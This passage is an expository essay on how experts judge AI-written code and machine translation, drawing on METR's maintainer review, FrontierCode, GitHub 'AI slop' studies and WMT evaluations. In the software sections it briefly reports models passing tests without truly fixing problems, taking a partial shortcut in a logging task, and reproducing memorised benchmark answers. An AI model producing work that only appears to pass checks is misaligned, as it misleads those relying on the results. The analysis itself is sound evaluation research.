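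Wages were easier to check than quality, so the testimony about them gives some idea of how reliable the witnesses were. The Leicester knitters who testified said that 96% of workers earned less than 15 shillings a week after deductions, while the masters' evidence put the share at 67%. The Victoria County History judges that the workmen were nearer the truth, partly because of what leading masters said. It also argues that witnesses on both sides greatly exaggerated how far wages had fallen over the previous thirty years. The knitters were thus fairly accurate about what they were earning but less so about long-term change. By the same reasoning, their account of how a cut-up differed from a fashioned stocking deserves more trust than their belief that cut-ups had ruined the trade.

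The way cut-ups were made gives good reason to expect weaker seams, and experienced knitters said that the goods were poor. But none of these accounts of the inquiries of 1812 and 1845 includes a measurement of how long either kind of stocking lasted, so we don't know how much sooner a cut-up wore out. A poor family would have got a bargain if a cut-up cost half as much and lasted two-thirds as long, but would have been cheated at almost any price if it came apart in the first week.

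## What software maintainers reject after the tests pass

Programmers in the early 1950s doubted that a machine could write programs as good as theirs, and they had good reason. They wrote machine code by hand, as long lists of elementary instructions for the computer to run. A compiler translates something closer to ordinary algebra into those instructions. John Backus, who led the IBM team that built the FORTRAN compiler, later wrote that the automatic systems of the time slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten. He feared that programmers would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. Both sides agreed that speed was the standard, and his team changed the programmers' minds with figures.

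IBM released FORTRAN in 1957. In a conference paper that year, Backus and his colleagues described a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a job in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days and would not have made it noticeably faster. This was a single case chosen by the compiler's makers, and the speed of the hand-coded version was only an estimate. But any customer could run the same comparison on their own program. Backus later cited an April 1958 survey of 26 computer sites, more than half of which used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems. Because these customers could time the compiled programs, their use of FORTRAN is much better evidence of quality than the sales of single-press lace.

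Programmers could settle the argument over FORTRAN's compiled code by measuring its speed, because hardly anyone had to read that code. To change a program, they edited the FORTRAN and compiled it again. People still read and alter much of the code that AI models write, so they may have good reason to object to it even when it runs fast and gives the right answers.

### What tests leave out

An automated test is a small program that runs part of a larger one and compares the result with the expected one. A test for a shop's software might calculate the price of a £100 coat with 20% tax and check that it is £120. The comparison takes a fraction of a second and isn't affected by self-interest. But if new code also emptied the customer's basket, the tests would miss it unless someone had written one for that.

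Many projects therefore also rely on human review. In open-source software, whose code anyone can read, an outsider proposes a change by submitting a pull request. A maintainer, a programmer who decides which changes the project accepts, then merges it into the program, asks for revisions or rejects it. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, explain that maintainers consider not only whether a change is correct but also whether it fits the project's conventions, design and architecture. They also cite research showing that acceptance depends partly on the contributor's reputation and earlier dealings with the project, so a maintainer may reject a change for reasons unrelated to the code's quality.

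*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of code that works but a maintainer would reject. The task was to send every warning in a C++ program through one new function, LOG_WARNING. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each multi-line warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the file would contain only the first line of each multi-line warning.

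This hidden flaw may never do any harm. A maintainer who rejects the change is predicting that it will make the program harder to maintain. Counting how often similar changes later needed repair could test that prediction, but the maintainer must decide whether to merge long before such a count is possible.

### How often maintainers turn down code that passes

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often maintainers would reject AI-written code that had passed its tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its change passes tests that it never sees.

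Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one on Sphinx, which generates documentation; and one on pytest, a testing tool. The pull requests covered 95 of the benchmark's problems and came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude. The maintainers accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the change was to being fit to merge.

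METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, so they had no obvious financial reason to be harsh. It did not tell them where any of the changes came from. METR points out that they may sometimes have guessed, because AI-written code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember a change that the project had merged.

METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. These were seeded items, work of known quality used to check the raters. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They estimated that these changes were on average 90% of the way to being ready to merge, so many of the rejections probably concerned details.

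If all 47 changes were sound, the maintainers' F, the share of sound work they flagged, was 32%. At that rate, even if they had refused every unsound change, a refusal would multiply the odds that a change was unsound by only about 3 (100/32), which raises a probability of 50% to 76%. Some of the 47 may have had real faults that the original reviewers missed, in which case a refusal is stronger evidence of a fault.

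METR allowed for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, the model scores 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because all the human changes passed the tests.

Before the division, the models scored on average 34.9 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers. After it, the gap was 24.2 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or roughly a third after the division. Without the human changes for comparison, a reader would have blamed the models for about 11 points that came from how the maintainers treat anyone's code.

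The correction is rough. The baseline comes from only 47 human changes, so chance alone could put its true value anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. For a model with a raw rate of 34%, the corrected score could be as low as 42% or as high as 62%. Dividing by the baseline is also incomplete, because it accounts for good changes that maintainers wrongly reject but not for bad ones that they wrongly accept.

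METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. The mildest was poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards. Other changes broke another part of the program, and some passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. The acceptance rate hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude models.

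To test whether maintainers were rejecting changes only over the last few details, METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being fit to merge. About 85% of the human changes met this standard. The models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer, so we can't tell whether the projects differed or only the maintainers did. METR also found weak evidence that the gap was widening by about 10 points a year, but this trend mostly disappeared when METR counted only models that were state of the art when released.

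The difference looks larger when expressed as the length of task a model can handle. If passing the tests counts as success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of solving a problem that would take a person about 50 minutes. That length drops to about 8 minutes if the maintainers' judgment is used instead. METR considers both numbers unstable because the benchmark contains few very short or very long tasks, but it is confident that the number based on tests is much higher. It adds that the gap makes its earlier finding that AI tools slowed down open-source developers slightly less surprising.

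These results don't show that the models wrote worse code than people would have under the same conditions. Human contributors usually revise a change after a maintainer objects, and the 47 merged changes had presumably been revised this way, while each model had one attempt. METR thinks that better instructions could remove many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the project's live test tools. However, METR told them that the changes had passed automated tests and asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The human changes averaged about 17 lines, so the results may not hold for larger changes. The newest model tested dates from 2025, and several generations have followed it.

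### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified takes its tests from the pull request that fixed each problem, and the person who wrote them was checking one particular solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems.

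In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify. One set of tests tried to load a function called get_annotation, a name that was not in the description, so a correct solution would fail if its author had chosen another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description did not ask for. One pull request had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the benchmark's description covered only one of them. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

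OpenAI found faulty tests in 59.4% of the problems it checked, but it had picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrongly reported the figure as a share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI found faults in 82 problems, or about 16% of all 500, and the true share is higher if the remaining problems contain faults too.

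This matters for METR's result because METR assumed that the maintainers would refuse any change that failed the tests. To check, it had them review 31 such changes, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. Correcting for that rate made little difference. But METR did not choose the 31 changes at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that tests wrongly reject fixes more often on the hardest problems. The real gap between tests and maintainers may therefore be somewhat smaller than 24 points.

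OpenAI at first recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while software engineers judged 249 to be broken in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers may have called more tasks broken because they saw more faults or because they were stricter.

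Some of these tests were too lax, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%. The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks, so if 27% to 34% were broken, at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark must have been broken tasks that the models passed. Lax tests might explain much of this, but models could also have passed an unreasonable test because they knew the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. On the older benchmark, OpenAI had found that its own model and rivals from Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

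OpenAI has a stake in these findings because a company benefits if a test its models fail is at fault. The Decoder noted that discrediting a contaminated benchmark could also hurt competitors that score well on it. But OpenAI published examples that any programmer can check, admitted that its own models had memorised answers, and withdrew advice it had given only months earlier.

### "Looks AI to me"

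Maintainers at work often reject code without giving a reason, unlike METR's maintainers, who had to give one for every refusal. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular projects on the software-hosting site GitHub for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or renamed as "AI slop", meaning low-value AI-generated material. They found 1,786 between July 2024 and July 2026. The monthly number peaked at 342 in May 2026 and stayed close to that for the next two months.

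Projects merged fewer than 1% of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected, while an earlier study, from before AI coding tools, found that projects merged about 85% of pull requests in general. The difference doesn't measure the average quality of AI-written code, because Raskin and colleagues collected only changes that a maintainer had already condemned, which excludes good AI-written changes that projects merged without comment.

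The reasons maintainers gave are more informative. The table lists some of the most common, from the 1,779 pull requests still available when the researchers read them. A pull request can have more than one reason.

| Reason for flagging or closing | Pull requests | What an outsider could do to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does not build | 42 | Build it |
| Does not fix the problem | 64 | Try to reproduce the problem |
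| No adequate evidence of testing | 67 | Look for tests |
| Duplicates another open proposal | 76 | Compare the two |
| Adds no value | 92 | Ask someone who knows the project |
| Makes no sense | 122 | Ask someone who knows the project |
| Breaks the project's rules on AI | 141 | Read the rules |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | Little |
| No reason given | 439 | Nothing |

A change that does not build is faulty, whatever the maintainer thinks of AI. Showing that a fix is wrong is nearly as easy. Judging whether a change is pointless requires knowledge of the project, but a second maintainer could confirm or dispute the judgment. Maintainers can often verify easily that a change breaks a rule on AI, but that need not mean the code is bad. Some projects allow AI if the contributor discloses it, while others ban it even when the change is excellent.

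"Looks AI to me" is a claim about who wrote the code. It is evidence of poor quality only if most changes that look that way in that project turn out to be poor. A maintainer may have learned this from experience, and acting on it can be sensible when a contributor can generate a change in a minute and a careful review takes an hour. The maintainer will lose a few good changes and save many hours. But rejections made on this basis all reflect the same general opinion of AI, so they are not separate proof of bad code.

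Maintainers gave no reason for about a quarter of all closures, although Raskin and colleagues describe these as a majority. Two projects, Hugging Face's transformers and a Python tool called click, account for 339 of the 439 unexplained closures. In the other projects, about a tenth of closures are unexplained. The researchers suspect that tired maintainers have stopped explaining their decisions, but a project may also have a policy of not answering such submissions.

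Maintainers openly objected to AI on personal or ideological grounds in only nine pull requests. The true number could be higher because, as Raskin and colleagues acknowledge, people may give a respectable reason for a decision they made on instinct. Contributors protested in only 4.1% of cases, but this is weak evidence that the maintainers were right, since someone who had spent a minute on a change would have little reason to defend it.

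Slop was also concentrated in a few projects. Only 76 of the 10,000 had any pull requests that the search could identify as slop, and half of those had fewer than five. These are minimum figures, because the search missed projects that use other words for it or just close bad submissions.

### The bug reports sent to curl

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, has publicly condemned some AI-generated work and praised some of it. For years curl paid people who reported security flaws. In January 2024 Stenberg complained on his blog that some reports now came from AI models, and that they took longer to dismiss than older kinds of worthless reports because they looked polished. By then the project had received 415 reports under the scheme, of which 64 described real security flaws and 77 described ordinary bugs.

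His complaints had grown sharper by May 2025, when he wrote that the project had not yet seen one valid security report made with AI help. That July he estimated that about 20% of the year's reports were AI slop and that only about 5% of all reports had described genuine vulnerabilities.

Then in September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools. Stenberg called the findings "truly awesome", and the project made about fifty fixes. The faults were real, though most were small.

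Stenberg praised Rogers's list knowing that AI had helped to produce it, so he was evidently not condemning reports just because they involved AI. His praise also went against his public position, which makes it more credible. A bug report is unusually easy to judge, because a programmer can follow its steps and see whether the fault occurs. Stenberg's experience suggests that the problem was partly how people used the tools. Rogers was a specialist looking for faults, whereas someone hoping for a reward could paste a chatbot's answer into a form and leave curl's maintainers to check it. Raskin and colleagues cite a January 2026 article in which the news site BleepingComputer reported that curl was ending the rewards after a flood of AI slop.

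### A benchmark that uses maintainers' standards

Lu and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the AI programming agent Devin, released FrontierCode in June 2026 to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. More than 20 maintainers from 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and set out in advance what would make a solution acceptable.

Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would not merge a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on all the criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as style. Automated tests check whether the code works, and other checks detect changes to files the model had no reason to touch. If the model writes its own tests, the graders run them on the original, broken program, where they should fail. Another AI model grades readability and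 design against the maintainers' written criteria.

Writing the rules down beforehand avoids the problem with the strict psychiatrist, whose standard became known only in an interview. The maintainers also had to test their rules for both kinds of error. Each tried to get a bad solution to pass, then wrote a valid solution that differed from the expected one and checked that it passed. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly passes solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro.

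In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on FrontierCode 1.1. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. It also gives more weight to thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. The same models scored lower on the new version.

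| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the highest score in the company's comparison.

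Maintainers could probably merge more than 49.1% of the model's changes, because the score gives less than full marks to a solution that clears every blocker but has some stylistic faults. These scores are not comparable with METR's, because METR divided its scores by a human baseline and no one has done that with these.

The standard is also higher than the one the projects themselves applied. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged. Cognition's reviewers often found subtle faults in the merged versions, including one security hole that they reported to the project. A human contributor whose work the project accepted might therefore fail too. The benchmark shows how far AI models fall short of what careful maintainers want, but the gap between the models' work and what maintainers usually get may be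 smaller.

Cognition has a stake in the ranking because it sells one of the models in it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised that model's score of 50.0% on version 1.1, which put it third among the eight models that Cognition later compared. The model came sixth on version 2.0, and its score fell by almost exactly as much as that of Kimi K3, the model Cognition built it from. These results suggest that Cognition did not design the new version to favor its own product.

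The companies that make the models seem to accept at least part of the maintainers' complaint. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes "cleaner code style" as an improvement in the new models, although ugly code can pass every test.

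## Why professional translators find errors that other readers miss

A translation can't be tested by running it, as a program can, so claims about the quality of machine translation rest mostly on people reading the output. Their judgments depend a good deal on who they are and how much of the text they see. Researchers learned this in a dispute that began in 2018, when Microsoft said its software translated Chinese news as well as professionals did.

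### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine and human translations of the same texts. They added that a machine could reach parity and still make mistakes, and that parity in Chinese news might not carry over to other languages or subjects.

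The raters were bilingual crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each saw one Chinese sentence with one English version and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. To catch careless workers, Hassan and colleagues slipped in deliberately damaged translations and excluded anyone who failed to notice. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and a professional translation 68.5, a difference that chance could easily explain. Google Translate averaged 54.1.

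Under this definition, parity is easier to reach when raters are bad at telling translations of different quality apart, and raters who couldn't do this at all would pass every machine. The crowd workers could see some differences, since they rated Google Translate far below the professionals. But the damaged sentences showed only that the workers were paying attention, and a worker who notices obviously bad English may still miss a wrong name in a smooth sentence.

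### Running the test again with professionals

Microsoft released its data, so other researchers could show the same translations to different raters. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of each sentence. The raters went through each article in order and could see the Chinese sentences before and after the one they were ranking. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) combines these results with a second experiment, in which professionals chose between Microsoft's version and the human one, sometimes for isolated sentences and sometimes for whole articles.

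The table shows the effect of each change. The leads for source text and raters are in points calculated statistically from the rankings, and they show only roughly how far apart two translations are.

| What changed | Weaker test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Chinese translated from English: machine leads by 0.29, possibly by chance | Original Chinese: human leads by 0.74 |
| Raters | Researchers: human leads by 0.38, possibly by chance | Professional translators: human leads by 1.05 |
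| Text shown to professionals | Single sentences: 50% find the machine more accurate and 41% the human, possibly by chance | Whole articles: 37% find the machine more accurate and 52% the human |

All the results in the right-hand column are statistically significant.

The source text matters because half of Microsoft's 2,001 test sentences were originally written in English. The organisers of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, had translated them into Chinese, and Microsoft's system then translated them back. Translated prose tends to be simpler than original prose, and the half that began in Chinese did use a more varied vocabulary. Toral and colleagues also reanalysed the crowd workers' scores. On sentences that began in Chinese, the human translation scored about 5 points higher out of 100, a difference of borderline statistical significance. On the others, it scored no higher.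 The crowd workers had apparently noticed some of the difference in quality, but the easier sentences hid it in the combined scores.

The professionals distinguished human from machine translation more sharply than the researchers did, and they agreed with each other more often. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the professionals scored 0.25, which is still low, and the researchers scored 0.13. Läubli and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 11 languages, in which crowd workers rated machine output higher than professional translators did and corrected very little of it. The study's explanation was that people without translation training miss the subtle differences that make one version more suitable than another.

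Professionals need to see the whole text, as an article about a festival in Hong Kong shows. Microsoft's system called the event the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Someone judging only the English of the second sentence would have no particular reason to suspect an error.

Professional training alone was therefore not enough. Professionals who saw only single sentences preferred the human version's English but, like Microsoft's crowd workers, could not tell the two versions apart on accuracy.

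These experiments were small, with five people taking part in one and four answering each question in the other. But in 2019 WMT changed its rules to give raters original source texts and the surrounding context. A Czech system that had beaten the human translation under the 2018 rules then lost to a human translation.

The outcome also depended on which human translation was compared with the machine's. Läubli and colleagues ordered a second human translation from an agency that had a native speaker polish the English. Professionals who read whole articles found the first human translation more accurate than the polished one by 64% to 27%, and did not clearly prefer the polished one to the machine's. One of the researchers then checked 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them.

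| Sentences out of 150 with | First human translation | Polished human translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| A wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| A missing word | 37 | 69 | 56 |

The polishing had apparently removed some of the meaning. A sentence about executives who had recently been meeting with Apple lost the word "recently", which the machine translation had kept. The flaw was hidden from readers who did not know Chinese.

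### Marking errors one at a time

A score out of 100 doesn't show what the rater noticed. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) method, raters must mark each error. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it for comparing translation systems at Google.

The rater reads the translation against the original, with the whole document in view, and highlights each faulty stretch of text. The rater then names the type of error, such as a mistranslation, an omission or an awkward phrase, and grades its severity. A major error is a real mistake in meaning or grammar, a minor error is a smaller imperfection, and a neutral error is purely a matter of opinion. A passage loses 5 points for each major error, 1 for each minor error, 0.1 if the minor error is in punctuation, and none for a neutral error. A passage too garbled to mark up loses 25 points, which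 is the most any passage can lose, because raters mark no more than five errors in each.

Suppose a French medicine leaflet says: "Ne prenez pas ce médicament à jeun. En cas de vertiges, consultez votre médecin avant de reprendre le traitement." It tells patients not to take the medicine on an empty stomach, and to see a doctor before restarting it if they have felt dizzy. Here are two invented translations:

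- Fluent: "Take this medicine on an empty stomach. If you feel dizzy, see your doctor before restarting treatment."
- Clumsy: "Do not take this medicine with the stomach empty. In case of dizziness, consult your doctor before the restarting of the treatment"

| Translation | Marked text | Type of error | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | "Take" | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| Clumsy | "with the stomach empty" | Awkward style | Minor | 1 |
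| Clumsy | "before the restarting of the treatment" | Awkward style | Minor | 1 |
| Clumsy | No final full stop | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

The fluent translation loses by 5 points to 2.1, although almost anyone who saw only the English would choose it.

The result depends on the weights. If a major error counted for 2 points, the clumsy version would lose by a tenth of a point. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems, so the weight does not measure harm to readers. They also dropped the "critical" grade that many versions of MQM include, because they expected raters to disagree about what counted as critical. As a result, a missing "not" carries the same penalty in a medicine leaflet as in a football report.

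### What the crowd missed

Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to translations from WMT's 2020 competition. Each text had ten versions, including three human translations for English to German and two for Chinese to English. Six professional translators per language pair marked the errors without knowing who or what had produced each version. Separate groups of professionals and crowd workers gave each passage a score from 0 to 6.

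| Average score out of 6 | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, best human | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| English to German, best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Chinese to English, best human | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| Chinese to English, best machine | 5.11 | 4.03 |

On the German texts, professional translators and crowd workers gave the best human translation similar scores, but the professionals scored the best machine translation more than a point lower than the crowd workers did. Greater strictness alone would have lowered both scores. On the Chinese texts, the professionals were stricter about everything, and they also saw a difference between human and machine translation that the crowd workers did not.

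The error marking ranked every human translation above every machine translation. In German, the best human version lost 0.75 points per passage and the best machine version lost 2.02. For translations from Chinese, the figures were 3.43 and 5.03. WMT's official ratings, by contrast, placed one human translation from Chinese last of nine. Those ratings came from crowd workers who had compared each version with another human translation, not with the Chinese original.

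WMT's German raters also ranked a human translation last out of ten. It was a paraphrase in which linguists had reworded an existing translation as freely as they could. The professionals in Freitag and colleagues' study ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. But WMT's German raters included both researchers and translators, so some people with relevant experience presumably marked the paraphrase down too.

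Translators who gave simple scores ranked the systems in almost the same order as those who marked errors. But they saw a smaller gap between human and machine translation, and the two sets of ratings correlated only moderately on individual passages, at about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues suggest that having to point to an error stops raters from penalising a translation just because it is not literal. Some of the disagreement may also be ordinary variation between people, since different translators did the two tasks.

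Professional translators differ in how strictly they mark. Among those marking translations from Chinese, the strictest took off an average of 6.27 points per passage and the most lenient 3.50, although each had a similar mix of work. Freitag and colleagues estimated that ranking systems reliably would need about 950 ratings per system for English to German and about 3,700 for Chinese to English. One translator's opinion of one page is therefore weak evidence about a system, even when that translator is good at finding errors.

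### Machines pass the reference translations

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, checked how human reference translations ranked against machine translations in three years of WMT's MQM results. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, none ranked first in any of the three pairs that WMT rated with MQM.

| Language pair, 2024 | Rank of human translations | Human passages with an error |
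|---|---|---|
| English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% |
| English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

These results also make the lead that MQM raters gave human translations in 2020 more credible. Raters who could recognise human work and favoured it regardless of its quality would have kept ranking it first.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from the following year. Professional raters could see the surrounding document, and for most languages they marked major and minor errors before giving an overall score. The human translation was in the top group, whose ratings were too close to separate, in only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked ahead of the other models in 14.

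A machine translation that beats a reference translation has beaten one human translation, which may not be a professional's best work. In the podcast episode *AI Translation State of the Art with Tom Kocmi and Alon Lavie*, WMT's Kocmi noted that the human translators face fatigue and time pressure and may not start from a machine's draft. He still considers claims of human parity unreliable. The rankings do show that current models can do better than a translator working under those conditions, and many paid translations are produced under similar ones.

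Human translators did better in 2026. *In the Blind* (2026), a paper by a team that entered that year's competition, recalculates the standings from WMT's published human ratings. Translations that people wrote from scratch came first among 44 systems. But human translations existed for only six of the 16 language pairs in the analysis, and the raters judged different systems on partly different texts, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

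An AI model's ratings of translations from the same competition differed from the human ratings. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an average rank of 13.3 for human translation from scratch and 1.3 for machine drafts that people had corrected. One explanation in the paper is that the model scores translations leniently when they follow the structure of the original and marks down freer ones. The human ratings fit this explanation, and Freitag and colleagues suspected the same weakness in crowd workers.

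### Knowing where to look

Bilingual readers can miss an error because they don't think to check for it. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,456 examples that leading models translate badly. Contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten models failed on it. One example is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Models translating it into Czech used a feminine word for "nurse", although the nurses must be men. Each example comes with at least one rule describing the mistake to look for.

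Zouhar and colleagues asked 22 people fluent in the relevant languages to score translations of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them.

| Average score out of 100 | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Gap | 4.4 | 22.7 |

The gap grew fivefold once the raters knew what to check. Some of them may have noticed the errors the first time and thought them unimportant. The rules also favour the human translation, because the same person wrote the rules and the translation. Contributors chose these texts to be hard for machines, so the scores don't show how models perform on ordinary texts.

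Even so, the experiment suggests what professional experience might add. A translator who has corrected many drafts knows that gender, names and negatives often go wrong, and so has something like a set of rules in mind. Without seeing the rules, the models passed all of them on an average of 7% of the examples. When Zouhar and colleagues showed them the rules first, the average rose to 90%. The models could usually produce the right translation, but failed to detect that the sentence needed special care.

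### Fiction

Kocmi and colleagues found that literary texts were the easiest for machines to translate in 2025, but this is weak evidence about published literature. WMT picked the most difficult news, speech and social media texts it could find, but had too little fiction to select for difficulty. Its English fiction consisted of two chapters of an amateur story from the website Archive of Our Own. One criterion for the Japanese fiction was a style accessible to modern readers. The organisers had also chosen kinds of text that raters could judge without specialist knowledge.

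Error marking is not well suited to fiction either. In Freitag and colleagues' German data, raters graded fewer than 5% of awkward phrases as major errors. A translated novel that was accurate but slightly flat in every paragraph would lose only about a point per paragraph. A literary translator who calls such a book bad may be right by a standard that the scores barely reflect.

### Complaints about post-editing

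Many translation jobs now consist of correcting a machine's draft, called post-editing. A translator may object to this because it pays less than translating from scratch, because it is tedious, or because the finished text is worse. Only the last is a complaint about quality. A client could resolve the complaint about pay by raising the rate, without changing the translation. If the translator would happily post-edit at the rate for translating from scratch, the complaint was probably about money, which doesn't make it less reasonable. Tedium is harder to separate from quality, since a bored editor may miss more errors.

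The evidence on the quality of post-edited text is mixed. In Microsoft's 2018 test, crowd workers scored a corrected Google translation slightly but significantly below a professional translation from scratch, and Läubli and colleagues cite several studies in which traces of the machine's wording survived the editing. Machine drafts have improved a lot since then. *In the Blind* reports that in the 2026 ratings, post-edited translations had 0.81 marked errors per passage, compared with 1.22 for translations from scratch. But the post-edited ones had slightly more major errors, 0.36 against 0.30. Editors may be fixing small slips but missing some plausible-looking mistakes, although the raters may not have seen the two kinds of translation on the same passages.

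In those standings, *In the Blind* ranked post-editing eighth when it averaged over passages and second when it averaged over documents. A translator and a client could therefore cite different ranks and both be correct.

The type of text also matters. The trade publication tcworld (2026) describes an industry benchmark in which no way of working was best for everything. On informational texts that demand factual accuracy, human input did better than post-editing a language model's draft. This gives some support to translators who say that quality suffers when they post-edit technical or medical material.

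For a 2026 task in which software predicts how people will rate translations, WMT (2026) told entrants that any reference translations would be machine output that either people had post-edited or automatic methods had selected and reviewed. Software that scores translations by their similarity to such references may undervalue good translations that are worded differently from the machine output.

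### Whether readers need to care

An error that only professionals notice can still matter to readers. A patient whose medicine leaflet reads fluently but wrongly says to take the pills on an empty stomach will do so, and will have no complaint about the translation. A client can reasonably dismiss flaws that readers would see and not mind, such as a stiff phrase in an instruction manual, but not errors that readers can't detect.

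In Freitag and colleagues' data, the professionals seem to have found mostly serious errors. In both language pairs, accuracy errors made up about three-quarters of the gap between the best human translation and the best machine translation. On the Chinese texts, the human and machine translations lost almost the same number of points for minor errors, 0.74 and 0.79 per passage, and nearly all the difference came from major ones. Those systems date from 2020, and current models may make a different mix of errors.

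The client's reply holds best when people read for the gist and can recover from a mistake. Someone choosing a hotel from twenty translated reviews loses little if one of them is wrong, and someone chatting with a foreign colleague can ask what a strange sentence meant. The reply fails when a person acts on a single sentence and cannot check it, as with a dosage, a contract clause or a witness statement. News is somewhere in between, because a misnamed festival does little harm but a quotation that reverses what a minister said could do a lot.

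Readers of a translated novel are the best judges of whether they enjoyed it, so their satisfaction counts for more than it does with a contract. But they can't tell whether the original was funnier, and if they find the book dull, they may well blame its author.

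## How a stake in the result, or knowing a machine did the work, changes ratings

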